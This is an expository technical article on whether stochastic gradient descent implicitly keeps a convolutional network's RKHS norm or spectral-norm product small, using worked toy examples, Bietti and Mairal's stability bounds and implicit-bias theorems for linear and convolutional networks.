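# Does stochastic gradient descent keep the norm of a convolutional network small, and its predictions stable?

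## What the question asks

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Engineers usually train such networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which a program picks a random batch of examples, works out how the error on that batch changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A trained network is stable if a small change to the image, such as faint noise or a slight shift, changes its prediction only slightly. Theorems guarantee stability when a certain norm of the network, a number that measures its size, is small. Ordinary training doesn't use that norm. The question is whether SGD keeps it small anyway, and so keeps the predictions stable.

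### A network with one filter

A ring of four pixels is enough to make the problem concrete. Write the image as $x=(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$, with $x_1$ coming after $x_4$. The network has one filter, with the two weights $1$ and $-a$. At each position the filter computes $x_i-a\,x_{i+1}$, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces any negative result with zero, and the last layer adds up the four results with a weight of ½ each:

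$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max(0,\;x_i-a\,x_{i+1}).$$

Suppose the training set holds two images. One is striped, $(1,0,1,0)$, and should score 1. The other is plain grey, $(½,½,½,½)$, and should score 0. Any score above ½ counts as "striped". With $a=1$, the filter responds to each step from bright to dark, and the network gets both scores right. Every network with $a \geq 1$ gives the same two scores, because in the striped image $a$ either multiplies a zero or produces a negative number that the ReLU removes. The networks give different scores on other images. If the two dark pixels of the striped image rise from 0 to 0.1, the score falls to 0.9 with $a=1$ and to 0 with $a=10$.

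Two standard quantities capture the difference. The spectral norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches an input vector. For this filter, applied around the ring, it is $1+a$. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. A ReLU never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. The last layer here has spectral norm 1, so that product equals the filter's norm, $1+a$.

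| | $a=1$ | $a=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the two training images | 0 | 0 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 11 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 9 |
| Length of the shortest change that brings the striped image to the threshold | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The product is larger than the Lipschitz constant in both columns, and twice as large in the first. In deep networks the gap can be much larger, because a layer's worst-case input may be one that the layer below cannot produce. Papers also differ in how they measure each layer's norm. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2019) takes the spectral norm of the filters themselves, without sliding them across the input, which gives $\sqrt{1+a^2}$ for this example.

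The norm and the Lipschitz constant mean little without the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and the threshold by ten makes both quantities ten times larger but leaves every label the same. Stability depends on the norm relative to the margin, the amount by which a training example's score clears the threshold. Both networks in the table have a margin of ½ on both images, so they can be compared fairly.

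### Kernels and the RKHS norm

The other norm in the theorems comes from kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms. A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product $\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$ of their representations under a fixed map $\Phi$. Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of the functions that are linear in that representation, $f(x)=\langle f,\Phi(x)\rangle$. The RKHS norm $\|f\|$ is the length of $f$ as a vector in this space. If $\Phi(x)$ is simply $x$, the functions are linear classifiers and the norm is the length of the weight vector. A richer $\Phi$ allows far more complicated functions of the image, each of which still has a norm.

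Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, constructed a representation of this kind for images. It takes overlapping patches, sends each patch through a fixed non-linear map into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, averages neighbouring results (an operation known as pooling), and repeats all this layer by layer. They proved that the resulting RKHS contains a large class of CNNs with smooth activation functions. For any such network the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

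$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;\|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|.$$

Mairal (2019), in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part I*, explains that this inequality is appealing because it separates the effects of architecture and learning, which a neural network normally mixes. The distance between the representations depends on the architecture and is the same before and after training. Learning affects the bound only through $\|f\|$. In the four-pixel example, the patch size and the pooling would determine $\Phi$, and the trained weight $a$ would affect only $f$. The representation $\Phi$ can be stable to small shifts and stretches of the image, and when it is, a network with a small RKHS norm is stable to them too. Mairal, in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part II*, therefore regards the RKHS norm as a natural quantity for stability to deformations as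 well as a traditional measure of a model's complexity.

Nobody can compute the RKHS norm of a deep CNN exactly, and Bietti and colleagues could only bound it from below and above. Because $\Phi$ never increases distances, the norm is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant, so a smoothed version of the example with $a=10$ has an RKHS norm of roughly 9 or more. The upper bound increases with each layer's spectral norm, and the gap between the two bounds can be wide. The ReLU is also outside the RKHS because it has a sharp corner. For networks with ordinary ReLUs, Bietti and Mairal proved a separate stability bound with the product of spectral norms in place of $\|f\|$. "The norm" in the question can therefore mean either the RKHS norm or this product.

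### Where the question comes from

Bietti and Mairal raised the issue in the closing discussion of their paper. Their bounds require a small RKHS norm, or a small product of spectral norms, and they acknowledged that both are "difficult to control with standard approaches to learning CNNs, such as backpropagation". Traditional kernel methods avoid the difficulty by adding the norm to the training objective as a penalty. Convolutional kernel networks, a CNN-like design that works with finite-dimensional approximations of $\Phi$, also avoid it, because their stability depends on the norm of the last layer's weights, which a standard penalty controls. A generic CNN has no such means of control, and earlier in the paper they remark that people typically train CNNs by SGD with little regularisation.

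Other researchers had already suggested that the optimisation algorithm helps networks to generalise, meaning to predict well on new examples. Bietti and Mairal thought it "may be plausible" that the algorithm also affects the RKHS norm or the spectral norms. They called for a better understanding of this implicit regularisation (a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective), but did not study it in their paper.

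However, CNNs trained with SGD are highly unstable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to alter the prediction, and Bietti and Mairal took this as a sign that the RKHS norm "may be quite large". This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a single adversarial example gives a lower bound on the norm. In the four-pixel network with $a=10$, a change of length 0.14 lowered the score by a full point, so any norm that satisfies the inequality above must be at least 7. A large product of spectral norms would have been weaker evidence, because it gives only an upper bound, and Bietti and Mairal point out that the true RKHS norm may be well below it. They did not settle how large the norm is relative to the margin in networks of practical size.

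Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), has three research questions, one of which is how a network's Lipschitz continuity evolves during training. Luo observes that earlier work had focused more on imposing Lipschitz constraints than on the underlying principles.

### What backpropagation does

Bietti and Mairal mention backpropagation in their remark, but reading it literally would mislead. Backpropagation computes gradients. It applies the chain rule at each layer, from output to input, to find the rate at which the objective changes with each weight. SGD then uses those rates to take its step. The procedure does not restrict what the objective may contain.

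*Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates the gradients for a network with one hidden layer. The objective is $J=L+s$, where $L$ is the loss on the data and $s=\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W^{(1)}\|_F^2+\|W^{(2)}\|_F^2\right)$ is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, with strength set by the constant $\lambda$. The gradient for each weight matrix $W$ is the gradient of the data loss plus $\lambda W$. In the four-pixel network at $a=10$, both training errors are zero, so the data loss has zero gradient and SGD on that loss alone leaves $a$ at 10. If the penalty is added with $\lambda=0.01$, the same backpropagation routine gives a nonzero gradient, and one step of size 0.1 moves $a$ to 9.99.

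Penalties closer to the RKHS norm work in the same way. One method from Bietti and colleagues searches a batch for the image and small perturbation that together raise the score most, then backpropagates through the difference between the scores with and without the perturbation. So backpropagation can help control a norm when the objective includes one. The question of whether backpropagation alone keeps predictions stable is about training on the data loss alone, with no norm penalty or constraint.

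### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that SGD keeps the norm small may mean only that, out of the many weight settings that fit the data, SGD tends to end at one where some measure of size is low. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, make this idea precise by looking for a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ such that explicitly minimising $L+\mathcal{R}$ has the same effect as running the actual training procedure on the loss $L$. Proofs are the best evidence for such a penalty, but according to Rudoler and colleagues, rigorous analysis is mostly confined to simple settings such as matrix factorisation, shallow or linear networks, and gradient descent on the full data set. For larger networks, they propose estimating the penalty from the training run itself, by comparing the weight updates with the gradient of the loss and fitting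 a candidate penalty to the difference. This method can only find penalties from the family the researcher proposes, and they warn that a close fit does not by itself show that retraining with the penalty would recover the original network.

Even if stochastic gradient descent favours a small value of some norm, that norm may not be the one that stability depends on. For example, multiplying the filter $(1,-1)$ by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten doesn't change the function that the four-pixel network computes. The product of its spectral norms stays at 2, but the sum of its squared weights rises from 3 to about 200. A theorem about one of these quantities therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the other, such as an inequality between them. Without one, researchers can measure both during ordinary training to see whether they move together, or penalise one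 and test whether predictions become more stable. Tests with perturbed images measure stability directly, whichever norm a theory favours, but they cover only the images and perturbations tested.

The strongest claim is that the norm is guaranteed to be small. This does not follow from the other two claims, because even the smallest-norm function that fits the data may have a large norm. Bietti and Mairal explain that if a task assigns different labels to two slightly deformed copies of an image, any function that separates them by a given margin must have a large RKHS norm.

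To guarantee a small norm before training, we would need a theorem that limits the norm of the network SGD returns, given the data, the architecture and the step size. One proven case of SGD ending at a large norm rules out any such theorem whose conditions the case meets, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Low norms in a hundred ordinary runs would be good evidence about typical behaviour, but they wouldn't guarantee a low norm in the next run.

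The task is easier after training, because we can compute an upper bound for the finished network. With $a=10$, the product of spectral norms is 11 and the margin is ½, so no change shorter than about 0.045 can alter either training label. The shortest change that alters the striped image's label is 0.07, so the guarantee is valid but somewhat pessimistic. A failed search for adversarial examples gives no such guarantee, because these searches establish only lower bounds on the norm. Bietti and colleagues likewise say that training with penalties built on lower bounds gives no guaranteed control of the RKHS norm. A fixed limit on each layer's spectral norm does give a guarantee in advance, but that guarantee comes from the limit rather than from SGD.

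## Theorems linking a network's norm to its stability

Bietti and Mairal derive their stability bounds by tracking how a small change in an image affects the representation $\Phi$ and, in turn, the prediction.

### Building the representation

Bietti and Mairal treat an image as a function that assigns a colour to every point of a plane, because smooth deformations are easier to describe on a plane than on a grid of pixels. Each layer of their representation applies three operations to the output of the layer below.

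Patch extraction replaces the value at each point with the patch of values around it. On the four-pixel ring, with patches of two pixels, the striped image $(1,0,1,0)$ becomes the patches $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each pixel appears in two patches, so the operation also divides by $\sqrt2$ to keep the Euclidean norm of the data unchanged.

Kernel mapping sends each patch $z$ to a point $\varphi(z)$ in an RKHS of its own. The kernel that defines this space is

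$$K(z,z')=\|z\|\,\|z'\|\;\kappa(u),\qquad u=\frac{\langle z,z'\rangle}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|},\qquad \kappa(u)=\sum_{j\ge0} b_j u^j,$$

where no $b_j$ is negative and both $\kappa(1)$ and the slope $\kappa'(1)$ equal 1. One example is $\kappa(u)=e^{u-1}$. Apart from scaling, the coordinates of $\varphi(z)$ are the patch's length, its pixel values, the products of pairs of pixel values, the products of triples, and so on. A function that is linear in $\varphi(z)$ can therefore be very non-linear in the pixels.

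This mapping never pushes two patches further apart. The slope of $\kappa$ is at most 1 for $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $\kappa(1)=1$, so $\kappa(u)\ge u$ over the whole range. It follows that

$$\|\varphi(z)-\varphi(z')\|^2=\|z\|^2+\|z'\|^2-2\|z\|\|z'\|\kappa(u)\;\le\;\|z\|^2+\|z'\|^2-2\langle z,z'\rangle=\|z-z'\|^2.$$

For example, two perpendicular patches of length 1 are 1.41 apart before the mapping and 1.12 apart after it, if $\kappa(u)=e^{u-1}$.

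The weights for pooling follow a Gaussian bell curve, whose width in layer $k$ is the pooling scale $\sigma_k$. Averaging cannot increase distances either, so the full stack of layers satisfies

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|\le\|x-x'\|.$$

Such a map is called non-expansive. Bietti and Mairal also prove that the bound fails for any constant smaller than 1. If $x$ is a very smooth image and $x'$ is a slightly brighter copy of it, $\Phi$ leaves the distance between them almost unchanged. The architecture doesn't protect against such changes, so any protection has to come from a small $\|f\|$.

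### From the representation to the prediction

Functions in the RKHS are linear in $\Phi(x)$, so the main inequality takes one line to prove:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|=|\langle f,\,\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rangle|\le\|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|\le\|f\|\cdot\|x-x'\|.$$

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and the second from the non-expansive property. If $\|f\|=2$, noise of length 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2 for any image.

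Bietti and colleagues used this inequality to bound the error on new images when an adversary may change each image by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose that the two labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the threshold is 0. Then with high probability over the choice of $N$ training images, and for every $\gamma>0$, the adversarial error is at most

$$\text{(share of training images with margin below }\gamma+2\varepsilon\|f\|)\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|f\|\,B}{\gamma\sqrt N}\right).$$

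Here $B$ is the root-mean-square length of $\Phi(x)$ over the training images, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A larger norm makes both terms worse. With plenty of data, the second term is negligible, and the guarantee is good if most training images have a normalised margin (the margin divided by $\|f\|$) well above $2\varepsilon$.

### Shifts and deformations

The bound for noise is of little use when an image shifts. Shifting the striped image by one pixel gives $(0,1,0,1)$, which is at distance 2 from the original, more than the original's own length of 1.41. Yet the four-pixel network gives both images the same score, because its last layer adds up the filter's responses over all positions, so a bound for shifts has to account for this pooling.

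Bietti and Mairal describe a deformation by a smooth function $\tau$ that specifies how far each point moves, so that the deformed image is $L_\tau x(u)=x(u-\tau(u))$. The largest displacement is $\|\tau\|_\infty$. The quantity $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ measures how sharply the displacement varies from place to place, and hence how much the image stretches, bends or rotates. It is zero for a pure shift. For a representation with $n$ layers, they prove that

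$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\le\Big(C_1(1+n)\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\frac{C_2}{\sigma_n}\,\|\tau\|_\infty\Big)\|x\|,$$

provided that $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\le\tfrac12$ and the radius of the patches in each layer is at most $r$ times the pooling scale of the layer below. Multiplying the right-hand side by $\|f\|$ gives the corresponding bound on the prediction.

The proof moves the deformation past each operation in turn, from the image to the last layer's output. Shifting an image before extracting patches gives the same result as shifting afterward, and the same is true of pooling. With a deformation, the two orders give slightly different results, and the difference at each layer is at most $C_1\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ relative to the length of the image. The $n$ layers and the final pooling step each contribute one such error, which explains the factor $1+n$. Later layers don't magnify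 earlier errors, because every operation is non-expansive. The remaining deformation of the last layer's output adds a term proportional to $\|\tau\|_\infty/\sigma_n$, because pooling has already blurred that output at scale $\sigma_n$, and moving a blurred map by a distance much smaller than the blur hardly changes it.

For two-dimensional images, the paper's formula gives $C_2 \approx 5$. If the last layer pools at a scale of 100 pixels, shifting the image by one pixel moves the representation by at most 5% of the image's norm, $\|x\|$. The bound becomes trivial once the shift exceeds about 40% of the pooling scale, because the two representations each have norm at most $\|x\|$ and so are at most $2\|x\|$ apart.

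For images, the constant $C_1$ grows with patch size, roughly as $r^3$, which favours small patches. Small patches require more layers to reach a given pooling scale, which increases the factor $1+n$, but this has a much smaller effect. Suppose that the pooling scale must grow by a factor of 729 between the input and the last layer, and that each layer multiplies it by about $r$. With $r=3$ this takes six layers, and $r^3(1+n)$ is $27\times7=189$. With $r=9$ it takes three layers, and the result is $729\times4=2{,}916$, about 15 times as large. Bietti and Mairal note that this agrees with the common use of 3×3 filters in deep networks.

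The theorem is useful because $\Phi$ keeps the information in the image as well as being stable. A representation that mapped every image to zero would be perfectly stable but would lose all of that information. Bietti and Mairal prove that the original image can be reconstructed from $\Phi(x)$ if no layer reduces the resolution by a factor larger than its patch size. Mairal writes that preserving the signal requires little pooling between consecutive layers, but the overall pooling scale still grows exponentially with depth.

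Bietti and Mairal tested these predictions on handwritten digits, using two layers so that they could still compute the kernel. They compared a reference digit with sets of 20 other images and measured the average distance between the representations. The distance grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation, larger patches tended to increase it, and stronger pooling in the last layer reduced the extra distance that shifts caused. The experiment supports the bound on $\Phi$, but it involved no trained network, so it gives no information about $\|f\|$.

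The deformation bound also requires images without arbitrarily fine detail, so it assumes a slight initial blur at scale $\sigma_0$, as any camera would produce. As $\sigma_0$ shrinks, the number of layers needed to reach a given pooling scale grows, and the bound gets worse. Some such limit is hard to avoid, because a network whose first layer has a large filter tuned to very fine stripes can react strongly to a tiny deformation. If that network lies in the RKHS with a finite norm, the main inequality implies that $\Phi$ must change too.

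### Placing a trained network in the space

None of this applies to a trained CNN unless the CNN belongs to the RKHS. To show that it does, Bietti and Mairal start with a single neuron. It has a filter $g$ and a smooth activation function with a power series, $s(u)=\sum_j a_ju^j$, and computes

$$z\;\mapsto\;\|z\|\;s\!\left(\frac{\langle g,z\rangle}{\|z\|}\right).$$

The factors of $\|z\|$ ensure that doubling the patch doubles the output, as it would with a ReLU. Each power $\langle g,z\rangle^j$ is a weighted sum of products of $j$ pixel values, and those products are coordinates of $\varphi(z)$, so the neuron is linear in $\varphi(z)$. Adding up the squares of the weights it needs gives a bound on its squared norm:

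$$G(\|g\|^2),\qquad\text{where}\quad G(t)=\sum_{j\ge0}\frac{a_j^2}{b_j}\,t^j.$$

The neuron is in the space if this sum is finite, which requires the coefficients $a_j$ to shrink fast enough compared with the $b_j$. Only sufficiently smooth activation functions meet that condition.

The same argument applies to each later layer. A second-layer filter forms weighted combinations of first-layer neurons. Those neurons are vectors in the first layer's RKHS, so their weighted combinations are too. The second-layer filter therefore acts on the first layer of $\Phi$ just as the first-layer filter acted on pixels. Pooling and the final layer are linear, so the argument also covers them.

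Bietti and Mairal give two bounds on the norm of the resulting network. Their Proposition 13 uses the lengths of the individual filters but multiplies by the number of channels at each layer, which makes it very loose for wide networks. Proposition 14 removes that factor by using matrix norms:

$$\|f\|^2\le\|w_{n+1}\|^2\,G\Big(\|W_n\|^2\,G\big(\|W_{n-1}\|^2\cdots G(\|W_1\|_F^2)\cdots\big)\Big).$$

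Here $w_{n+1}$ contains the last layer's weights. For layers 2 to $n$, $\|W_k\|^2$ is the squared spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, averaged over the positions in the patch. The first layer uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), averaged in the same way.

This bound is a nested function of the layer norms, and it reduces to a plain product only when the kernels and activations are linear. Otherwise, it can be far larger than the product. For example, suppose $\kappa(u)=e^{u-1}$ and the activation is the same function, so that $G(t)=e^{t-1}$. If every layer norm is at most 1, then $\|f\|\le1$. If every convolutional layer has norm 1.5 and the last layer has norm 1, the bound on $\|f\|$ is about 31 for two convolutional layers and about $10^{462}$ for three, while the product of the three convolutional norms is 3.4.

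The true norm may be far smaller than the bound in Proposition 14. Different weight vectors can represent the same function of the image, and the RKHS norm is the length of the shortest one (strictly, the infimum of their lengths). The proposition bounds the length of one such vector, constructed in the proof from the network's layers, which need not be the shortest.

### Networks with ordinary ReLUs

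Networks with ordinary ReLUs fall outside the space, because the ReLU has no power series around its corner. In *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels*, Scetbon and Harchaoui (2020) constructed an RKHS for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. It contains all such networks, of any width, whose activation functions have a Taylor series. Scetbon and Harchaoui point out that the corresponding space for the kernel that approximates a ReLU network does not contain the ReLU networks either.

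One response is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function that closely resembles it. Bietti and colleagues do this and write $f$ for both the original network and the smooth one. They acknowledge that the two networks' predictions may differ slightly, and hope that methods derived for the smooth network will work on the original. A bound on the smooth network's norm is therefore not strictly a theorem about the trained ReLU network.

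Bietti and Mairal's separate bound applies to ReLU networks directly. Suppose that an activation function maps zero to zero and never increases distances, which is true of both the ReLU and tanh. A layer with spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ then stretches the difference between two patches by at most that factor. The deformation proof still works if it carries these factors along, and the result is

$$|f(L_\tau x)-f(x)|\le\|w_{n+1}\|\prod_{k=1}^{n}\|W_k\|\;\Big(C_1(1+n)\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\frac{C_2}{\sigma_n}\|\tau\|_\infty\Big)\|x\|.$$

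Added noise changes the score by at most the same product times the length of the noise. The deformation bound still assumes Gaussian pooling and patches of limited size, so it doesn't cover every ReLU network in use.

When the product of spectral norms replaces the RKHS norm, the representation is no longer fixed during training, because the learned weights affect every layer the image passes through. Unlike the RKHS norm, the product also gives no direct guarantee of accuracy on new images. Other researchers have proved such guarantees using products of spectral norms, but Bietti and Mairal note that those results also involve other matrix norms and do not directly support convolutional structure.

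### Bounds on a norm that nobody can compute

A traditional kernel method expresses its solution as a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training images, so the solution's norm can be computed from the kernel values between those images. The norm of a deep CNN cannot be computed this way, because training produces filters rather than such a sum, and Bietti and colleagues state that evaluating the kernel is intractable in their setting.

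The lower bounds start from a general fact about Hilbert spaces: the length of $f$ is the largest value of $\langle f,u\rangle$ over all vectors $u$ of length at most 1. Any particular choice of $u$ therefore gives a lower bound. For two images $x$ and $y$, the vector $(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y))/\|x-y\|$ has length at most 1 because $\Phi$ is non-expansive. Substituting it gives

$$\|f\|\;\ge\;\frac{f(x)-f(y)}{\|x-y\|}.$$

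The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the ratio on the right-hand side over all pairs. As $y$ approaches $x$, the ratio becomes a slope, so the length of the input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ at any image is also a lower bound on the constant. If the set of allowed inputs is convex (has no gaps or dents), the largest gradient length equals the Lipschitz constant.

In the four-pixel network with $a=10$, the largest gradient found depends on which images are searched. The gradient has length 7.1 at the striped training image. Its maximum length over all images without negative pixel values is 8.1, which occurs where the brightness falls more than tenfold at each of three successive steps. Reaching the full Lipschitz constant of 9 requires negative pixel values, which cameras do not produce. A search among training images can therefore miss the steepest point, but any gradient length it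 finds is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Deformations also give lower bounds on $\|f\|$. If a small deformation changes the score by some amount, $\|f\|$ is at least that amount divided by the theorem's upper bound on $\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|$.

On the other side, Proposition 14 gives an upper bound, which Bietti and colleagues write as an increasing function $\omega$ of the spectral norms of the $L$ layers. Together,

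$$\sup_x\|\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\|f\|\;\le\;\omega(\|W_1\|,\dots,\|W_L\|).$$

The RKHS norm can be much larger than the lower bound, even for a very simple function. An example is a single neuron with a filter of length 1 and a series of smooth activations that approach the ReLU. The neuron's Lipschitz constant can stay close to 1 throughout, but its RKHS norm must grow without bound. If the norms stayed bounded, a standard result on Hilbert spaces would place the limiting ReLU neuron in the RKHS, and it isn't there. Although a small RKHS norm is sufficient for stability, this example shows that predictions can also be very stable to noise when the norm is large.

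### Multiplying the layer norms

For ReLU networks, the upper bound is a product over the layers, so it grows quickly with depth. The table assumes ten layers, including the last, all with the same spectral norm. The final column shows the smallest perturbation that could use up a margin of ½ under the bound.

| Spectral norm of each layer | Sum of squared norms | Product | Most that a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the score | Perturbation length guaranteed safe with margin ½ |
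|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | about 58 | about 5.8 | about 0.009 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,024 | about 102 | about 0.0005 |

Training objectives usually contain sums rather than products, so it's useful to have an inequality between the two. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. Applied to the squared norms, this gives

$$\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|^2\Big)^{1/L}\le\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|^2,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|\le\Big(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|^2\Big)^{L/2}.$$

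The two sides are equal when all the layers have the same norm, as in the table. A small sum implies a small product, but the converse is false. Rescaling the four-pixel network, for example, raises the sum of squared spectral norms from 5 to about 400 while the product stays at 2.

A similar inequality holds for the sum of squared weights, the quantity used in ordinary weight penalties. A convolutional layer whose filters cover $k$ positions has a spectral norm of at most $\sqrt k$ times the square root of its sum of squared weights. If the squared weights in a network of $L$ layers sum to $S$, and no filter covers more than $k$ positions, the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most $(kS/L)^{L/2}$. For ten layers of 3×3 filters, the bound guarantees a product of 1 or less only if $S$ is below about 1.1, a severe restriction for a network of that size.

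A network can be stable even when the product of its layers' spectral norms is large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With five such pairs, the product is $10^{10}$ and the Lipschitz constant is still 1. ReLUs can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant further by removing some of the stretched signal.

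## Theorems on the norm that gradient descent favours

Mathematicians have worked out which norm gradient descent favours for linear convolutional networks, ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss, and very wide networks trained with squared error. The theorems cover training on the data loss alone. Most assume that every step uses the whole training set, or that the steps are infinitely small (gradient flow).

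### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an image $x$ the score $\langle x,\beta\rangle$ and predicts the label, $+1$ or $-1$, from its sign. The score's Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of $\beta$, $\|\beta\|_2$, so the classifier's predictions are stable only if $\|\beta\|_2$ is small relative to the margin.

Suppose the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is $e^{-q}$, where $q=y\langle x,\beta\rangle$ is the image's margin. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-q})$, which is the usual choice for classification, is almost the same when $q$ is large. If some $\beta$ classifies every training image correctly, neither loss has a minimum, because doubling that $\beta$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The norm of $\beta$ therefore grows without bound during training, and only its direction can converge.

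Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the direction of $\beta$ converges to that of the shortest vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. This happens because the images with the smallest margins dominate the loss late in training. An image with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. Each late step is therefore almost entirely a weighted sum of these images, and eventually so is $\beta$. The shortest vector that meets the margin requirement is exactly such a sum.

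Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues extended the result to fully connected networks without activation functions in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018). Such a network multiplies the image by several weight matrices in turn, so it is a linear classifier overall. If it has a single output, gradient descent brings this classifier to the same direction at any depth, provided the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients settle in direction.

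The distance from a training image to the decision boundary is its margin divided by $\|\beta\|_2$. The shortest $\beta$ with margins of at least 1 therefore also keeps the nearest training image as far from the boundary as possible. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to show that gradient descent on a linear model gives the best possible robustness to perturbations of limited length. In this case, gradient descent favours the norm that determines stability, although even the largest possible distance to the boundary may be tiny.

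### Convolution in the Fourier domain

Gunasekar and colleagues then replaced the fully connected layers with convolutions. Their network applies $L-1$ convolutional layers to a ring of $D$ pixels, and a last layer computes the score. Each convolutional layer has one filter, which is as wide as the image. The network has no activation functions, so it still computes $\langle x,\beta\rangle$, and it can produce any $\beta$. It differs from the fully connected network only in how the weights combine to form $\beta$.

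The Fourier transform makes that combination simple. It expresses a signal as a sum of waves, and each Fourier coefficient $\hat x[d]$ records the strength and position of the wave with frequency $d$. A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by a filter weight. Shifting a wave leaves its frequency unchanged, and adding shifted copies of it gives another wave of that frequency. The filter can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift each wave, but it cannot turn one frequency into another. In other words, it multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a number of its own. With $L$ layers there are $L$ such factors at each frequency, and

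$$\hat\beta[d]=\hat w_1[d]\,\hat w_2[d]\cdots\hat w_L[d].$$

Gunasekar and colleagues also proved a general result for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies $\beta$ by a fixed power of that constant. Under the assumptions above, gradient descent on the exponential loss settles on a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights, subject to every margin being at least 1. To see which $\beta$ this favours, we need to know the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given $\beta$.

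The Fourier transform preserves sums of squares, so we can treat each frequency separately. The $L$ factors at frequency $d$ must multiply to $\hat\beta[d]$, and by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of their squares is smallest when all have size $|\hat\beta[d]|^{1/L}$. Adding up the frequencies gives

$$\min\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|w_l\|_2^2=L\sum_{d}|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}.$$

Minimising this sum is the same as minimising the ℓ$_{2/L}$ penalty on the Fourier coefficients. With two layers the exponent is 1, so the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This norm favours classifiers that use few frequencies, and the effect gets stronger with depth.

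In a fully connected network, the first layer can compute $\langle x,\beta\rangle$ up to scale and pass on that single number. The factors then multiply once rather than once per frequency, and the smallest sum of squared weights is $L\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$. This increases with $\|\beta\|_2$ at every depth, so depth does not change which norm is favoured.

### A two-pixel example

A two-pixel image has two Fourier coefficients. The sum of the pixels divided by $\sqrt2$ measures brightness, and their difference divided by $\sqrt2$ measures contrast. Suppose the only training image has coefficients $(4,3)$ and label $+1$, and its margin must be at least 1.

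| Norm minimised | Fourier coefficients of $\beta$ | Fourier ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Distance to the boundary | Change in each coefficient that the classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Fourier ℓ1 | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

The fully connected network learns the classifier in the first row, and the two-layer convolutional network learns the one in the second. The convolutional network relies only on brightness, which puts the decision boundary 20% closer to the image.

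With more pixels, the difference can be much larger. In an image of 1,024 pixels, with one pixel of value 1 on an almost invisible grey background, the Fourier coefficients all have nearly the same size. The one for overall brightness is slightly larger than the rest, so minimising the Fourier ℓ1 norm puts equal weight on every pixel. The boundary is then about 0.03 from the image, compared with about 1 for the shortest $\beta$, and lowering every pixel by about a thousandth reaches it. This is close to the worst case, in which the distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt D$.

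Faghri and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear convolutional network, trained by gradient descent under the conditions above, is maximally robust to perturbations that change every Fourier coefficient by a limited amount (last column of the table). Their experiments on synthetic data supported this, although the network approached the best classifier slowly. The guarantee applies only to linear networks. They also attacked deep classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with perturbations of this kind. Visually small changes reduced the accuracy of every model to almost zero, including models trained to resist other attacks.

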